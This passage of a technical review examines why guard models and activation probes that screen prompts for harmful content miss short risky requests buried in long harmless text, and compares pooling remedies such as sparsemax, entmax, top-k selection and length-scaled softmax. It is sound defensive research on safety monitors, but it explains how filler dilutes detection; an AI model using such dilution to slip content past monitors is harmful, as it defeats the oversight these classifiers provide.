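A gap between 5 and 6 in every head would produce the measured factors, but a mixture of very different heads is more plausible. If one head in ten had a gap of 8 and the others had none, the average share would fall from 26% to 8%, a factor of 3.2, even though nine heads in ten would put almost no attention on the passage. The heads in these guards do differ in this way, with the top 5% supplying between 28% and 52% of all the attention on the passage.

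Two features of the benchmark may also reduce the factor. One passage in five is at the very end of the text, where attention heads that favour tokens near the last one will attend to it at any text length. Passages in 256-word texts also had to fit within 256 words, while those in longer texts could be longer, so the passage's average share of the words may have fallen less than 128-fold.

### From attention to the verdict

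The guards' margins changed along with attention. With filler, the margin of "unsafe" over "safe" shrank in all six models. In several of them, it became negative for many unsafe texts, so the guard classified those texts as safe. With repeated passages, the margins did not fall systematically. A verdict changes only when the margin crosses zero, so a guard that starts with a large margin can lose much of that margin before it misses anything. This may be one reason some models held up until 16,384 words and others failed at 4,096.

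All three quantities fall as texts get longer, so they would be correlated even if none of them affected the others. Chen and colleagues therefore computed partial correlations, removing the part of each quantity that the logarithm of length predicts. They used 48 data points, one for each of the six models at each of the eight lengths.

| Pair of quantities | Correlation | After removing length |
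|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Attention and recall remain correlated at a given length. The relationship in the second row is nearly true by definition, because the verdict is "unsafe" when the margin is positive. The first row is more informative, but its 48 points come from only six models, whose logits are on different scales, and a model that attends more to the passage may have larger margins for some other reason. Chen and colleagues say that the correlations do not establish strict causality.

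Interventions give better evidence. On texts of 8,192 words and more, Chen and colleagues masked parts of the input so that the guards could attend only to what remained:

- With the whole text visible, the guards labelled 47.8% of the unsafe texts unsafe.
- With only the unsafe passage and the template visible, they labelled 70.2% unsafe.
- With an equal amount of random filler visible instead of the passage, they labelled 24.0% unsafe.

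Removing the filler while keeping the passage thus improves recall, but shortening the input alone does not. The last figure is also a kind of false alarm rate, since the visible text contained nothing unsafe. Some of the 47.8% may likewise be texts that the guards flagged without detecting the passage. The guards missed 29.8% of the passages even when the input contained nothing else, and dilution cannot explain those misses. The baseline is somewhat puzzling because the same six models reach no more than about 40% at these lengths in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

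Masking removes the filler from the whole computation, so it does not isolate the effect of attention at the last token. Chen and colleagues isolated this effect by multiplying the last token's attention to the passage by eight in the 5% of heads that best pick out unsafe passages. Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The last token's attention to the passage therefore affects recall, but restoring it in a few heads recovers much less than removing the filler does.

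### Finding harmful sentences one by one

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested whether models could find the harmful sentences in a text, which a guard's single verdict does not show. They gave three general-purpose chat models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came from datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, and each was about 30 tokens long. They repeated every setting 128 times with different random sentences.

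Given one sentence at a time, the models caught between 70.5% and 98.4% of the harmful sentences, depending on the model and the dataset. But only 28% to 59% of the sentences they flagged were harmful.

To test dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser fixed the number of harmful sentences at values between 10 and 100 and added harmless ones until the list had up to 200 sentences. All three models then found fewer of the harmful sentences, and a smaller share of the sentences they flagged was harmful. The total number they flagged stayed close to the true number of harmful sentences, but they increasingly flagged the wrong ones. The guard models in LongGuard, by contrast, mostly drifted towards calling everything safe. A lower threshold might partly correct that drift, but it could not correct a failure to locate the harmful sentences.

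The prevalence test held the length of the list constant, at values from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and varied the harmful share from 5% to 50%. Recall rose with the harmful share throughout. Ghorbanpour and Fraser report that performance peaks at a share of about 25%, but they are referring to macro-F1, which averages the scores for harmful and harmless sentences. Above 25%, the models kept getting better at finding harmful sentences but got worse at recognising harmless ones. Recall was lowest at the smallest harmful shares, which matter most for sparse evidence.

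In the position test, a quarter of the sentences in each 1,500-token list were harmful, and they were concentrated in the first, middle or last third. The chat models generally found them best in the first third and worst in the last, although Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two datasets. The guards in LongGuard, by contrast, did well at both ends of a prompt. The difference in tasks may explain this, since a guard gives one verdict immediately after reading the text, while the chat models had to write out a list.

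Part of the decline may come from the difficulty of writing that list, since with 200 sentences a model has to keep track of many numbers and produce a long answer. The input lists also contained much more evidence of harm than an encyclopedia document with one dangerous request in it. A revised version of the study, *On the Sensitivity of Instruction-tuned LLMs to Harmful Sentences in Long Inputs* (2025), reports the same patterns for Llama 3.1, with harmful shares down to 1% and inputs up to 30,000 tokens.

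### When one document is enough

One study of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents related to a user's query and adds them to the prompt, found a less consistent pattern than the expected one, in which dilution worsens with each added document. The researchers added five Wikipedia documents to each of 6,795 harmful queries and compared the verdicts of five guards with and without the documents. Three of the guards were Llama Guard models, and two were general OpenAI models prompted to act as guards.

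The documents changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of these changes replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. The average miss rate rose by 7.3 points. One document was enough to cause most of the changes, and using up to ten caused few more. She et al. conclude that length and the number of documents are unlikely to be the main cause.

Their data are more consistent with dilution than this suggests. If a query has 20 words and a document 200, one document cuts the query's share of the text from 100% to 9%, and nine more only cut it to 1%. The count of changed verdicts also doesn't separate new misses from corrections. With one document, about half of Llama Guard 3's changes were new misses, and corrections nearly cancelled them out. With ten documents, 75% were new misses. For Llama Guard 4, the share rose from 55% to 95%. In both models, the documents after the first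 pushed verdicts towards "safe".

She and her colleagues also tested 1,569 harmless queries from benchmarks that test for needless refusals. Adding the documents changed about 14% of the verdicts, and only a third of those changes were for the worse. Encyclopedia text therefore reduced false alarms on harmless queries but increased misses on harmful ones. The researchers suggest that guards may associate informative prose with safety, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated.

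If guards do treat such prose as evidence of safety, the filler is not quite uninformative to them. In the running example of the attention probe, uninformative tokens had a value of 0. If they had a value of −1, each would both take weight from the evidence and lower the output directly, so the output would drop below the threshold at about 19,900 tokens instead of 29,800. LongGuard's filler could have the same effect, because Chen and colleagues removed only text that guards classified as unsafe, not text that guards treat as especially strong evidence of safety.

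Two simple remedies achieved little. Instructing the guards to ignore any retrieved documents that the input might contain reduced the number of changed verdicts in three of the five guards, but in four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes was for the worse. Setting the larger OpenAI model to reason at length before answering reduced the share of changed verdicts by only about half a percentage point.

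### How far filler resembles real prompts

Chen and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with other filler, surrounding 800 passages with real conversations between users and chatbots, program code, or Chinese Wikipedia text. The table shows the average unsafe recall of the six guards whose attention they had studied.

| Filler | 256 words | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 68.7% | 44.0% | 30.3% | 27.3% |
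| Code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 57.0% | 49.0% |
| Chinese text | 71.7% | 51.0% | 44.3% | 38.7% |

Recall fell by 33 to 41 points, compared with about 50 points for the same six guards in the main benchmark, which used English Wikipedia text. The 800 passages are split across eight lengths and two labels, so each figure rests on roughly 50 unsafe passages. A difference of a few points between fillers could therefore be random, but the overall decline is far too large to be chance. Recall was lowest with conversation as the filler at every length shown, which is a concern because a long chat is the most natural of these settings. Real chats used as filler may also contain risky remarks, and a guard that flags one of those is credited with detecting an unsafe passage it missed.

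The subject of the filler had a smaller effect. Guards in the main benchmark caught 1.7 to 4.5 points more when the Wikipedia text was related to the passage. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guard sensitive to the risk. A study by She and colleagues found no consistent pattern, since related documents changed more verdicts than random ones in three guards and fewer in the other two.

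All these tests add text to a passage that was already complete, even where the two share a subject. In real prompts, the two often depend on each other. Someone may paste a chemistry paper and ask how to carry out its third step at home, which makes the paper part of the evidence. Guards are also better at detecting risky text at the start and end of a prompt, where people often put their requests. The 50-point fall is an average over positions and lengths that Chen and colleagues chose, and they name their reliance on constructed texts as the main limitation. To estimate a real service's miss rate from it, an operator would need to know how often users bury a short risky request in a long harmless document, and none of these studies measured that.

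## How can a classifier give uninformative tokens no weight?

Sparsification counters dilution by giving most tokens zero or negligible weight. Engineers also use "sparse attention" for methods meant to reduce the compute needed to process long inputs. These methods skip most tokens but are designed to reproduce the output of full softmax attention. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026), for example, counts a selected set of tokens as large enough if using only those tokens raises the model's prediction error by no more than 5%.

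A method that closely approximates softmax also reproduces its dilution. In the running example, ten indicative tokens with a score gap of 8 together get 3% of the softmax weight in a prompt of a million tokens. To cover 99% of the weight, a method would need to keep about 990,000 tokens, almost all of them uninformative.

Dropping tokens to save computation can also reduce dilution. *RedKnot* (2026) describes a system that runs language models on long prompts with less computation. The system scored slightly below full attention on short prompts but held up better on long ones, apparently because the tokens it dropped had mostly added noise. In the model used for this measurement, the fraction of tokens needed to cover 99% of the attention weight fell quickly as prompts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, so real attention can be much more concentrated than in the running example. For a risk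 classifier, though, keeping weight on the evidence matters more than matching the output of softmax.

### Keeping the top tokens

Written as a formula, with vᵢ for the value v · xᵢ of token i, hard max in an attention probe gives

output = vⱼ, where j is the token with the largest aⱼ

In the running example this is always one of the ten indicative tokens, so the output is 4 at every length.

Top-k selection keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens. We call this number r, because k already denotes the number of indicative tokens. With r = 10, only indicative tokens remain. With r = 50, the selection also keeps forty uninformative tokens. A plain average of the fifty values gives the indicative tokens 20% of the weight and produces an output of 0.8, which is below the threshold of 2. Softmax over the same fifty tokens gives the indicative tokens 99.9% of the weight. Neither percentage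 depends on n, because the rest of the prompt has no weight.

A fixed r may still be too small for a longer prompt. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) simulated normally distributed scores for 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. The number of tokens needed to cover a given share of the softmax weight grew in proportion to length. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, language models reading ordinary web text also needed more tokens as the context grew, but a smaller fraction of it. One possible reason for the growth is that added text contains tokens that outrank useful ones already present.

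A score cut-off keeps every token above a fixed score c, however many there are:

weight of token i = max(aᵢ − c, 0)

Any cut-off between 0 and 8 separates the two groups in the running example at every length. These weights do not have to sum to one, so if a harmless prompt has no token above the cut-off, every weight is zero and so is the output. Softmax and hard max weights always sum to one, so at least one token gets weight even in a prompt that contains no evidence.

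### Sharpening softmax

A lower temperature keeps softmax but exaggerates the differences between scores. Dividing every score by T changes the indicative share to

share = k·e^(D/T) / (k·e^(D/T) + n − k)

At T = ½ the gap of 8 becomes 16, and each indicative token gets e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million, times the weight of an uninformative one. At a million tokens the share is

88.9 million / (88.9 million + 1 million) ≈ 99%

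compared with 3% at a temperature of 1. But the multiplier e^(D/T) is still a constant, and n is not. The share falls to half when n reaches about k·e^(D/T), which is 89 million tokens, and at a billion tokens it is 8%. Every fixed temperature above zero has such a length.

That limit hardly matters in practice for a gap of 8, but it matters more when the evidence is weak. With a gap of 3 and the same temperature of ½, the evidence loses half its weight at about 4,000 tokens.

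Another option is to sharpen the scores more as the prompt gets longer. If softmax multiplies every score by s·ln n, the exponential e^(sD·ln n) simplifies to n^(sD), and

share = k·n^(sD) / (k·n^(sD) + n − k)

The share now depends on the product sD. If sD is above 1, the share approaches 100% as n grows. If sD is exactly 1, the share settles near k/(k + 1), or 91% for ten tokens, and if sD is below 1, it still falls to zero. Choosing s to leave the scores unchanged at 1,000 tokens gives s = 1/ln 1,000, or 0.145, so the share approaches 100% for any gap D above 6.9. In the running example, the share is then 97% at 1,000 tokens and 99% at a million.

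*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) used this scaling in translation models. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped when the models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and were tested on longer ones. Scalable-Softmax, a later method described in *TabICLv2* (2026), learns a separate s for each attention head. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) compared three versions of one model on finding a planted fact in long text. The version without scaling performed poorly on longer inputs, a constant multiplier of 1.5 helped, and a multiplier that grew with the logarithm of position helped most.

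*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical argument for the logarithm. In its simplified model, all tokens' vectors collapse into one direction if attention scores are scaled more slowly than ln n, and each token attends only to itself if they are scaled faster. Tokens attending only to themselves would be a problem inside a guard model, which has to combine information across tokens, but not in a probe that only pools once.

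### Weights of exactly zero

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced a replacement for softmax whose weights still sum to one but can be exactly zero. Sparsemax takes the vector of scores and returns the closest vector of valid weights. The solution has a simple form:

pᵢ = max(aᵢ − τ, 0)

The cut-off τ is whatever number makes the weights sum to one, so it moves with the scores. For the running example, let the k indicative tokens score M and all others score m:

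1. Suppose that only the indicative tokens get weight. They have equal scores, so each gets 1/k.
2. Then M − τ = 1/k, so τ = M − 1/k.
3. The other tokens get zero if m ≤ τ, which means that the gap M − m must be at least 1/k.

The condition does not depend on the prompt length n. Ten indicative tokens need a gap of only 0.1, whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a billion, while softmax needs a gap of 11.5 to give them half the weight at a million tokens. If the gap D is smaller than 1/k, every token gets some weight, but the indicative tokens' share approaches kD instead of zero as n grows. For example, ten tokens with a gap of 0.05 would keep half the weight at any length.

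Softmax and sparsemax belong to one family, α-entmax, which Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed for translation and similar tasks:

pᵢ = max((α − 1)aᵢ − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

The number α controls how readily weights become zero. Sparsemax is the case α = 2, and the formula approaches softmax as α falls towards 1. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) made α learnable during training.

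Vasylenko and colleagues generalise the three-step argument. If the background tokens all have the same score, they get zero weight once the gap reaches k^(−(α−1))/(α − 1), where k is the number of indicative tokens. For ten indicative tokens, this threshold is 0.1 at α = 2, 0.63 at α = 1.5 and 7.9 at α = 1.1. A setting as close to softmax as α = 1.1 would therefore only just give the background tokens zero weight in the running example.

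Adding a token below the cut-off also provably leaves every existing weight unchanged, which never happens under softmax. If s tokens have nonzero weight, the entropy of the weights cannot exceed ln s. In the running example, 10 of the 1,000,000 tokens have nonzero weight, so the normalised entropy H / ln n is at most ln 10 / ln 1,000,000, or 0.17, compared with 0.99 for softmax. If the number of tokens with nonzero weight grows no faster than n^β for some β below 1, the normalised entropy stays at or below β in the limit. This condition is needed because α-entmax can give many tokens nonzero weight.

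A related result about the last token is relevant to guard models. Barbero and colleagues showed that, under softmax, the last token's activation can be nearly identical for a long sequence and a copy with its final token repeated. Vasylenko and colleagues constructed inputs for which α-entmax keeps the two activations apart by a fixed distance at every length, and confirmed this numerically in a six-layer network. α-entmax can therefore avoid the collapse, though it might still occur on other inputs.

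### When background scores vary

The calculations so far assume that all uninformative tokens have the same score. Suppose instead that these scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, while the ten indicative tokens still score 8. About one uninformative token in 31,600 then scores higher than the indicative tokens, because 8 is four standard deviations above the mean. On average, a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains 0.3 such tokens, and a prompt of a million contains 32.

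The table shows the share of weight on the ten indicative tokens. The length-scaled row uses s = 0.145, and the cut-off row gives equal weight to every token above 7.

| Operator | Equal background, 1,000 tokens | Equal background, 1,000,000 | Varied background, 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Softmax, temperature ½ | over 99.9% | 99% | about 3% |
| Softmax, scores scaled by ln n | 97% | 99% | about 3% |
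| Hard max | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Top 10 tokens | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Score cut-off at 7 | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Sparsemax | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| α-entmax, α = 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Hard max and the top-10 rule select only background tokens, because 32 of them score higher than the evidence. Halving the temperature doubles the gap to 16, but it also doubles the background's standard deviation to 4. This raises the average of exp(score) by a factor of e⁸ and leaves an effective gap of 8.

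For sparsemax, the evidence must score 1/k above the highest background score, not just the average. The highest of n normal scores grows roughly as σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation. At a million tokens this is 10.5, so the evidence needs to score about 10.6 above the background average. Softmax would need 13.5 to give the evidence half the weight. Sparsemax's advantage therefore shrinks from more than 11 points to about 3, and the gap it requires again depends on length.

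Sparsemax also fails more abruptly than softmax. If the amounts by which background tokens exceed 8 add up to 1 or more, τ rises to at least 8 and the evidence gets zero weight. On average, the total reaches 1 at about 70,000 tokens. At that length, softmax still gives the evidence 5% of the weight, which a classifier with a carefully set threshold might detect. Measuring entropy would not reveal sparsemax's failure, because the entropy of its weights would stay low.

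The last column of the table is pessimistic in one respect, because the scores of real indicative tokens would also vary. With the same standard deviation of 2, the highest of the ten indicative tokens would score about 11 on average, above the 9.7 expected for the highest of a million background tokens. Hard max and sparsemax would then often find at least one indicative token, because they need only one to stand out. If a probe uses the same number to select and score tokens, a background token that outranks the evidence raises the output, so the risk is a false alarm rather than a miss.

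Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling*, address the same problem for cut-offs. A fixed cut-off of 7 in the varied example would let through 2 background tokens at 10,000 tokens and 233 at a million, so they raise the cut-off with length:

c(n) = β√(2 ln((n + 1)/κ)/d)

Here d is the number of coordinates in the query vector, β sets the strictness and κ is the number of irrelevant tokens the designer will tolerate. They prove that if β is at least as large as the scale of the noise, no more than κ irrelevant tokens pass on average at any length. The theorem does not guarantee that the evidence passes. With κ = 1, and on the scale of the running example, the cut-off would be 2√(2 ln n), which rises above 8 at about 3,000 tokens and discards all ten indicative tokens. This cut-off is stricter than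 the limit of one token requires, but even a cut-off that let through exactly one background token on average would exceed 8 at about 31,600 tokens.

### Which tokens the classifier learns from

Training follows the gradient, which measures how a small change in each score or parameter would change the classifier's error. A token whose gradient is zero has no influence on that training step. Under softmax with temperature T, the output S responds to a token's attention score as

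∂S/∂aᵢ = αᵢ(vᵢ − S)/T

where αᵢ is the token's weight. Every token therefore gets some gradient, unless its value happens to equal the output, but the amount is proportional to its weight. Early in training, when the weights in a 10,000-token prompt are all near 1/10,000, the signal from each token is very weak. If the weights have already concentrated on one token, its value nearly equals S and the other weights are nearly zero, so the attention scores almost stop changing. A very low temperature can cause this before the query vector has found the right tokens.

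A hard-max probe gives each token one score and outputs the highest, so only the highest-scoring token gets a gradient. In *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018) point out that scores are essentially random early in training, so each update depends on one randomly selected instance. Their instances were short stretches of audio, with labels only for whole clips. If a risky prompt has ten indicative tokens among 10,000 and the initial scores are random, the first token selected has a 99.9% chance of being uninformative.

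Suppose the highest-scoring token comes from a recipe somewhere in the prompt. The label is "risky", so training raises that token's score, which makes it more likely to score highest again. The scores of the indicative tokens change only to the extent that those tokens resemble the recipe token. Harmless prompts can correct the mistake, because training lowers the score of a recipe token that scores highest in one of them. The correction fails if similar recipes appear mainly in the risky training prompts. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) likewise notes that hard max pushes the highest-scoring audio frame in the right direction but may leave many other positive frames undetected.

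In an attention probe with separate scores and values, hard max also gives the query vector no gradient, because a tiny change in the attention scores usually doesn't change which token scores highest. For this reason, Vasylenko and colleagues could not train a top-k network that kept only one token, although they could train one that kept two.

One argument for hard max is that it gives a stronger training signal when evidence is sparse. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which studies the detection of false statements by language models, compares gradients when only s of T tokens respond to a feature. Under its assumptions, the squared size of the gradient is larger with max pooling than with mean pooling by a factor proportional to (T/s)². If ten of 10,000 tokens respond, that factor is about a million, up to a constant. However, max pooling gives this stronger signal about very few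 tokens, while mean pooling gives a weak signal about all of them. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) warns that training with attention pooling can arrive at degenerate solutions, because nothing forces the attention weights to respect the rule that one positive instance makes the whole bag positive.

Sparsemax gives a gradient only to tokens with nonzero weight. For those tokens,

∂S/∂aᵢ = vᵢ − (average value of the tokens with nonzero weight)

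and for all others it is zero. A token with no weight can return when the cut-off moves or when the query vector changes for some other reason, but its own value gives training no reason to bring it back. This can happen from the first step in a long prompt. If 10,000 tokens start with random scores that vary by only 0.01, sparsemax already gives zero weight to all but about 260 of them, and there is only about a 23% chance that any of the ten indicative tokens is included. Higher values of α increase the risk. On one retrieval task, Vasylenko and colleagues found that accuracy on long inputs peaked at α = 16 and then declined, which they attribute to weights collapsing onto one token and losing the gradient.

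Tokens that score below a cut-off get no gradient, and if every token falls below it, that part of the model stops learning from the prompt. Huang and colleagues call such attention heads "dead heads" and warn that they could become widespread if the cut-off is too strict. A learned cut-off can also end up too low. In *Elastic Threshold Attention* (2026), a single cut-off for all positions deprived the most demanding predictions of context. Those predictions had the largest errors, so training pushed the cut-off down. The remedy was to compute a cut-off from each token's own query, and about 70% of the variation in these cut-offs occurred within documents.

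Because of these problems, some designs train with soft weights but make a hard selection when used. McFee and colleagues first replaced the maximum over audio frames with a softmax-weighted average of the frames' probabilities. This gave every frame a gradient, but because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, no frame among m could have a weight above e/(e + m − 1). With 10,000 frames, that limit is 0.027%, less than three times an equal share. They therefore multiplied the probabilities inside the softmax by a learned number. At 0 the pooling is a mean, and as the number goes to infinity it approaches the maximum. The system uses this pooling to train on clip labels, then uses the frame predictions directly to locate sounds.

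An attention probe could do something similar. It could be trained with softmax on 1,000-token prompts, where each indicative token gets enough weight for the probe to learn from it, and then switched to hard max. At that length, the running example's output would change from 3.87 to 4, so the threshold of 2 would still work. The switch is less safe if background tokens held most of the weight during training. If indicative tokens received only 25% of the weight, training might have given them values of 16 to make up for it. Under hard max, a harmless token with a similar value could then reach the output undiluted, so the operator would need to set a new threshold after the switch.

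### Tests beyond the training length

Vasylenko and colleagues added a further adjustment to α-entmax. The spread between the highest and lowest of n normal scores grows as 2σ√(2 ln n), so at a fixed temperature α-entmax may keep too few tokens in long inputs. Their adaptive version multiplies the scores by

δ + β(ln n)^γ

before applying α-entmax. Each attention head computes β and γ from the activation at the current token. A positive γ sharpens the weights as the input grows and a negative one spreads them out. At δ = 0 and γ = −0.5, the multiplier exactly cancels the growing spread.

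The form of this rule was tested in a language model of about 120 million parameters, where every head learned a separate multiplier for each position. The curve with the power γ fit the learned multipliers better than a plain logarithm did, but it explained only 17% of their variation (R² = 0.17).

In their main experiments, they trained small networks on short inputs and tested them on much longer ones. The largest-item task is the one Veličković and colleagues had used to show dispersion in softmax. In associative recall, the input is a list of key-value pairs followed by four keys, and the network must write out the four matching values. In copying, the network must reproduce the whole input. For the hidden-number test, they trained language models with 420 million parameters on contexts of 2,048 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the training length below each test length.

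| Weighting | Largest item | Recall | Recall | Copying | Hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test length | 1,024 | 16,384 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Training length | 16 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 2,048 |
| Softmax | 53.8 | 80.2 | 3.0 | 85.5 | 0.8 |
| Softmax scaled by ln n | 74.7 | 90.6 | 26.7 | 95.8 | 75.2 |
| α-entmax, α = 1.5 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive α-entmax | 85.9 | 99.0 | 95.3 | 86.6 | 97.4 |

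The adaptive version is clearly best on every test except copying. Its gains seem to need both sparsity and the adaptive multiplier, although Vasylenko and colleagues conclude that sparsity is the critical factor. Plain α-entmax also produces exact zeros, but it did worse than length-scaled softmax in every column and worse than ordinary softmax on recall at 16,384 tokens. Softmax with the same adaptive multiplier reached only 21.7% on recall at 65,536 tokens.

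Plain α-entmax's accuracy on copying, a task that needs many tokens, fell to 28.5% at 512 tokens and to zero at 2,048. The adaptive version learned a negative γ in every head, which spread its weights out as the input grew. A top-k network limited to 32 tokens also failed at recall on long inputs. Its 32 tokens were half the input at the training length but 3% at 1,024 tokens, where accuracy was 6.2%.

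The largest-item task is closest to a pooling probe, because it uses one attention head to find one item in a growing set. Lowering the softmax temperature to 0.0004 raised accuracy at 1,024 items from 53.8% to 71.4%. Sparsemax reached 72.0%, keeping only the top two items reached 75.3%, and α-entmax with α = 16 reached 82.8%. Much of the improvement over ordinary softmax therefore came from concentrating the weights, which does not require exact zeros. The adaptive version reached 85.9% with the best of four fixed values of γ, and between 73.6% and 81.4% with the other three.

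Several choices make the networks appear to handle long inputs better than they would in ordinary use. For the recall and copying tasks, Vasylenko and colleagues selected the best saved version of each network by its accuracy at eight times the training length, so the results on longer inputs are not a fully independent test. They also reported the best of several runs. How the networks represented word order mattered even more. In the table, half the heads favoured nearby tokens and the other half had no position information. With rotary encoding, the usual method in current language models, every weighting scored zero on recall at 512 tokens.

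The kind of filler also made a difference. In the easier hidden-number test, where the filler is a few stock sentences repeated, the adaptive version was almost perfect at 8,192 tokens. In the harder test, which uses essays as filler, the adaptive version scored 25.4% at the same length, compared with zero for ordinary softmax. The sparsemax guarantee assumes that many background tokens have similar scores. Repeated sentences meet that assumption but essays do not, which may explain part of the drop.

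Huang and colleagues got more modest results when they trained language models of about 162 million parameters. Their method combines the rising cut-off with a second set of weights that it subtracts from the first to cancel noise. Over 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and the prediction error was practically the same as with softmax. When they hid a number in 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text, their model found it in 15 of 100 trials and a softmax model found it in 6. In the same study, an α-entmax model set only 43% of its weights to zero but scored best on three of four long-document tasks.

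No published study appears to have tested sparsemax or α-entmax for pooling tokens in a prompt-risk classifier, although a limited search may have missed one. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) applied sparsemax to the token outputs of text encoders, but not to detect risk. The closest safety tool is *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)* (2025), which uses sparsemax to combine a language model's layers. In a Llama 3 model, sparsemax kept an average of 2.4 of the 32 layers. The number of layers does not change with prompt length, so this result is not evidence about dilution in long prompts.

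## Can a probe trained on short prompts work on long ones?

An activation probe's pooling rule is a single formula, so an engineer can change it after training without changing the learned vector. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic did this to reduce dilution. They trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons.

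Cunningham and colleagues' first probe took the mean over all tokens, in both training and use. It detected harmful prompts less well than the smallest separate classifier in the comparison, a language model that needs about 0.6% of the monitored model's computation. They attribute the mean's weakness on long inputs to dilution.

### The highest moving average

The second probe has the same training but pools differently. It converts each token's score into a number sₜ between 0 and 1, then updates an exponential moving average as it goes through the prompt:

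mₜ = ½sₜ + ½mₜ₋₁, starting from m₀ = 0

The prompt's score is the highest value of mₜ. Each token in mₜ has half the weight of the one after it, so the latest five tokens have 97% of the weight and the rule works much like a short window.

Suppose that ordinary tokens score 0.1 and ten consecutive indicative tokens score 0.9. The moving average rises from 0.1 to 0.5 at the first indicative token, to 0.7 at the second and to almost 0.9 by the tenth. Its peak is the same whether the prompt has a hundred tokens or a million. The plain mean falls from 0.18 at 100 tokens to 0.1008 at 10,000, barely above the 0.1 of a prompt with no indicative tokens.

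Cunningham and colleagues tested the probes on about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 from earlier attempts to get past Anthropic's classifiers. They measured the share detected at false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. With the moving average, the probe ranked between a classifier that needs 2% of the monitored model's computation and one that needs 9%. The improvement over the mean comes from pooling alone, because the training was the same. They did not report results separately for short and long prompts, so some of the gain may come from short prompts whose evidence is concentrated in one place.

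Changing the rule after training creates a mismatch, because the probe learns to classify averages but then has to score single tokens, which vary much more. Cunningham and colleagues compensated by penalizing large weights 100 times as strongly as they did for probes that read a single position. Anthropic's later probes, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduce the mismatch. They average scores over consecutive tokens of a model's response, and their training gives most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm.

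A third probe in the 2025 study appended a question to the prompt, asking whether it contained harmful biological information, and read the activation of the last token. The question makes the model more likely to gather relevant information at that token. This probe did about as well as the moving average but needed more computation, because the model has to process the added question. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), an instruction to classify the input improved every type of probe tested, including those that pool over many positions. Much of the gain remained when the instruction used meaningless labels, so the request to classify seems to matter more than the description of the risk. Even with an added question, attention can carry only a limited amount of evidence to the end of a long prompt.

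### Short texts favour averaging

McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules on high-stakes interactions, two of them apparently new to activation probes. Their softmax probe uses one score per token as both attention score and value:

S = Σᵢ αᵢ(w · xᵢ), with weights αᵢ from softmax over (w · xᵢ)/5

Dividing by a temperature of 5 spreads the weights out, so the rule lies between the mean and hard max. The other new rule averages the scores in every run of 40 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average.

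Attention, softmax and the plain mean did best, with small differences between them. The mean was the best of the three when there was little training data. Hard max and the highest 40-token average nearly matched them on one set of medical dialogues, where single words may have been enough to determine the label, but did worse elsewhere. No text in the comparison was longer than 4,000 tokens.

Results from McKenzie and colleagues hint at dilution even at these lengths. They found that a harmful request could score lower when it followed a harmless one, such as a question about harassing people that came after a request for a Barcelona itinerary. The example was one of about 100 handwritten test prompts, and they did not measure how the score changed with the amount of harmless text.

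*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats part of the comparison with the same training data. On one outside dataset, the three probes that used every token scored between 0.737 and 0.774, and the two last-token probes scored 0.686 and 0.687. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares the same kinds of rule on texts of at most 1,536 tokens. An operator choosing a probe from such results would have reason to pick mean pooling.

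### A test with prompts of nearly a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues got a very different ranking in January 2026, when they tested probes on much longer text. Their probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, and were used to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests closely resemble ordinary security work, which makes false alarms hard to avoid.

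The training set consisted mainly of short prompts (under 10,000 tokens), of which 1,928 were risky and 1,206 harmless. To make long harmless prompts for testing, the team combined ordinary coding questions with the contents of software repositories. These prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The team made long risky prompts in a similar way, placing the risky request at the start, at the end or before the last repository. Because both classes had the same kind of filler, a probe could not separate them by recognising code.

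The team set each probe's threshold on short validation prompts by minimising

(50 × false alarm rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of misses. They then applied the same threshold to the long prompts, as the operator in the running example did.

### Pooling inside windows

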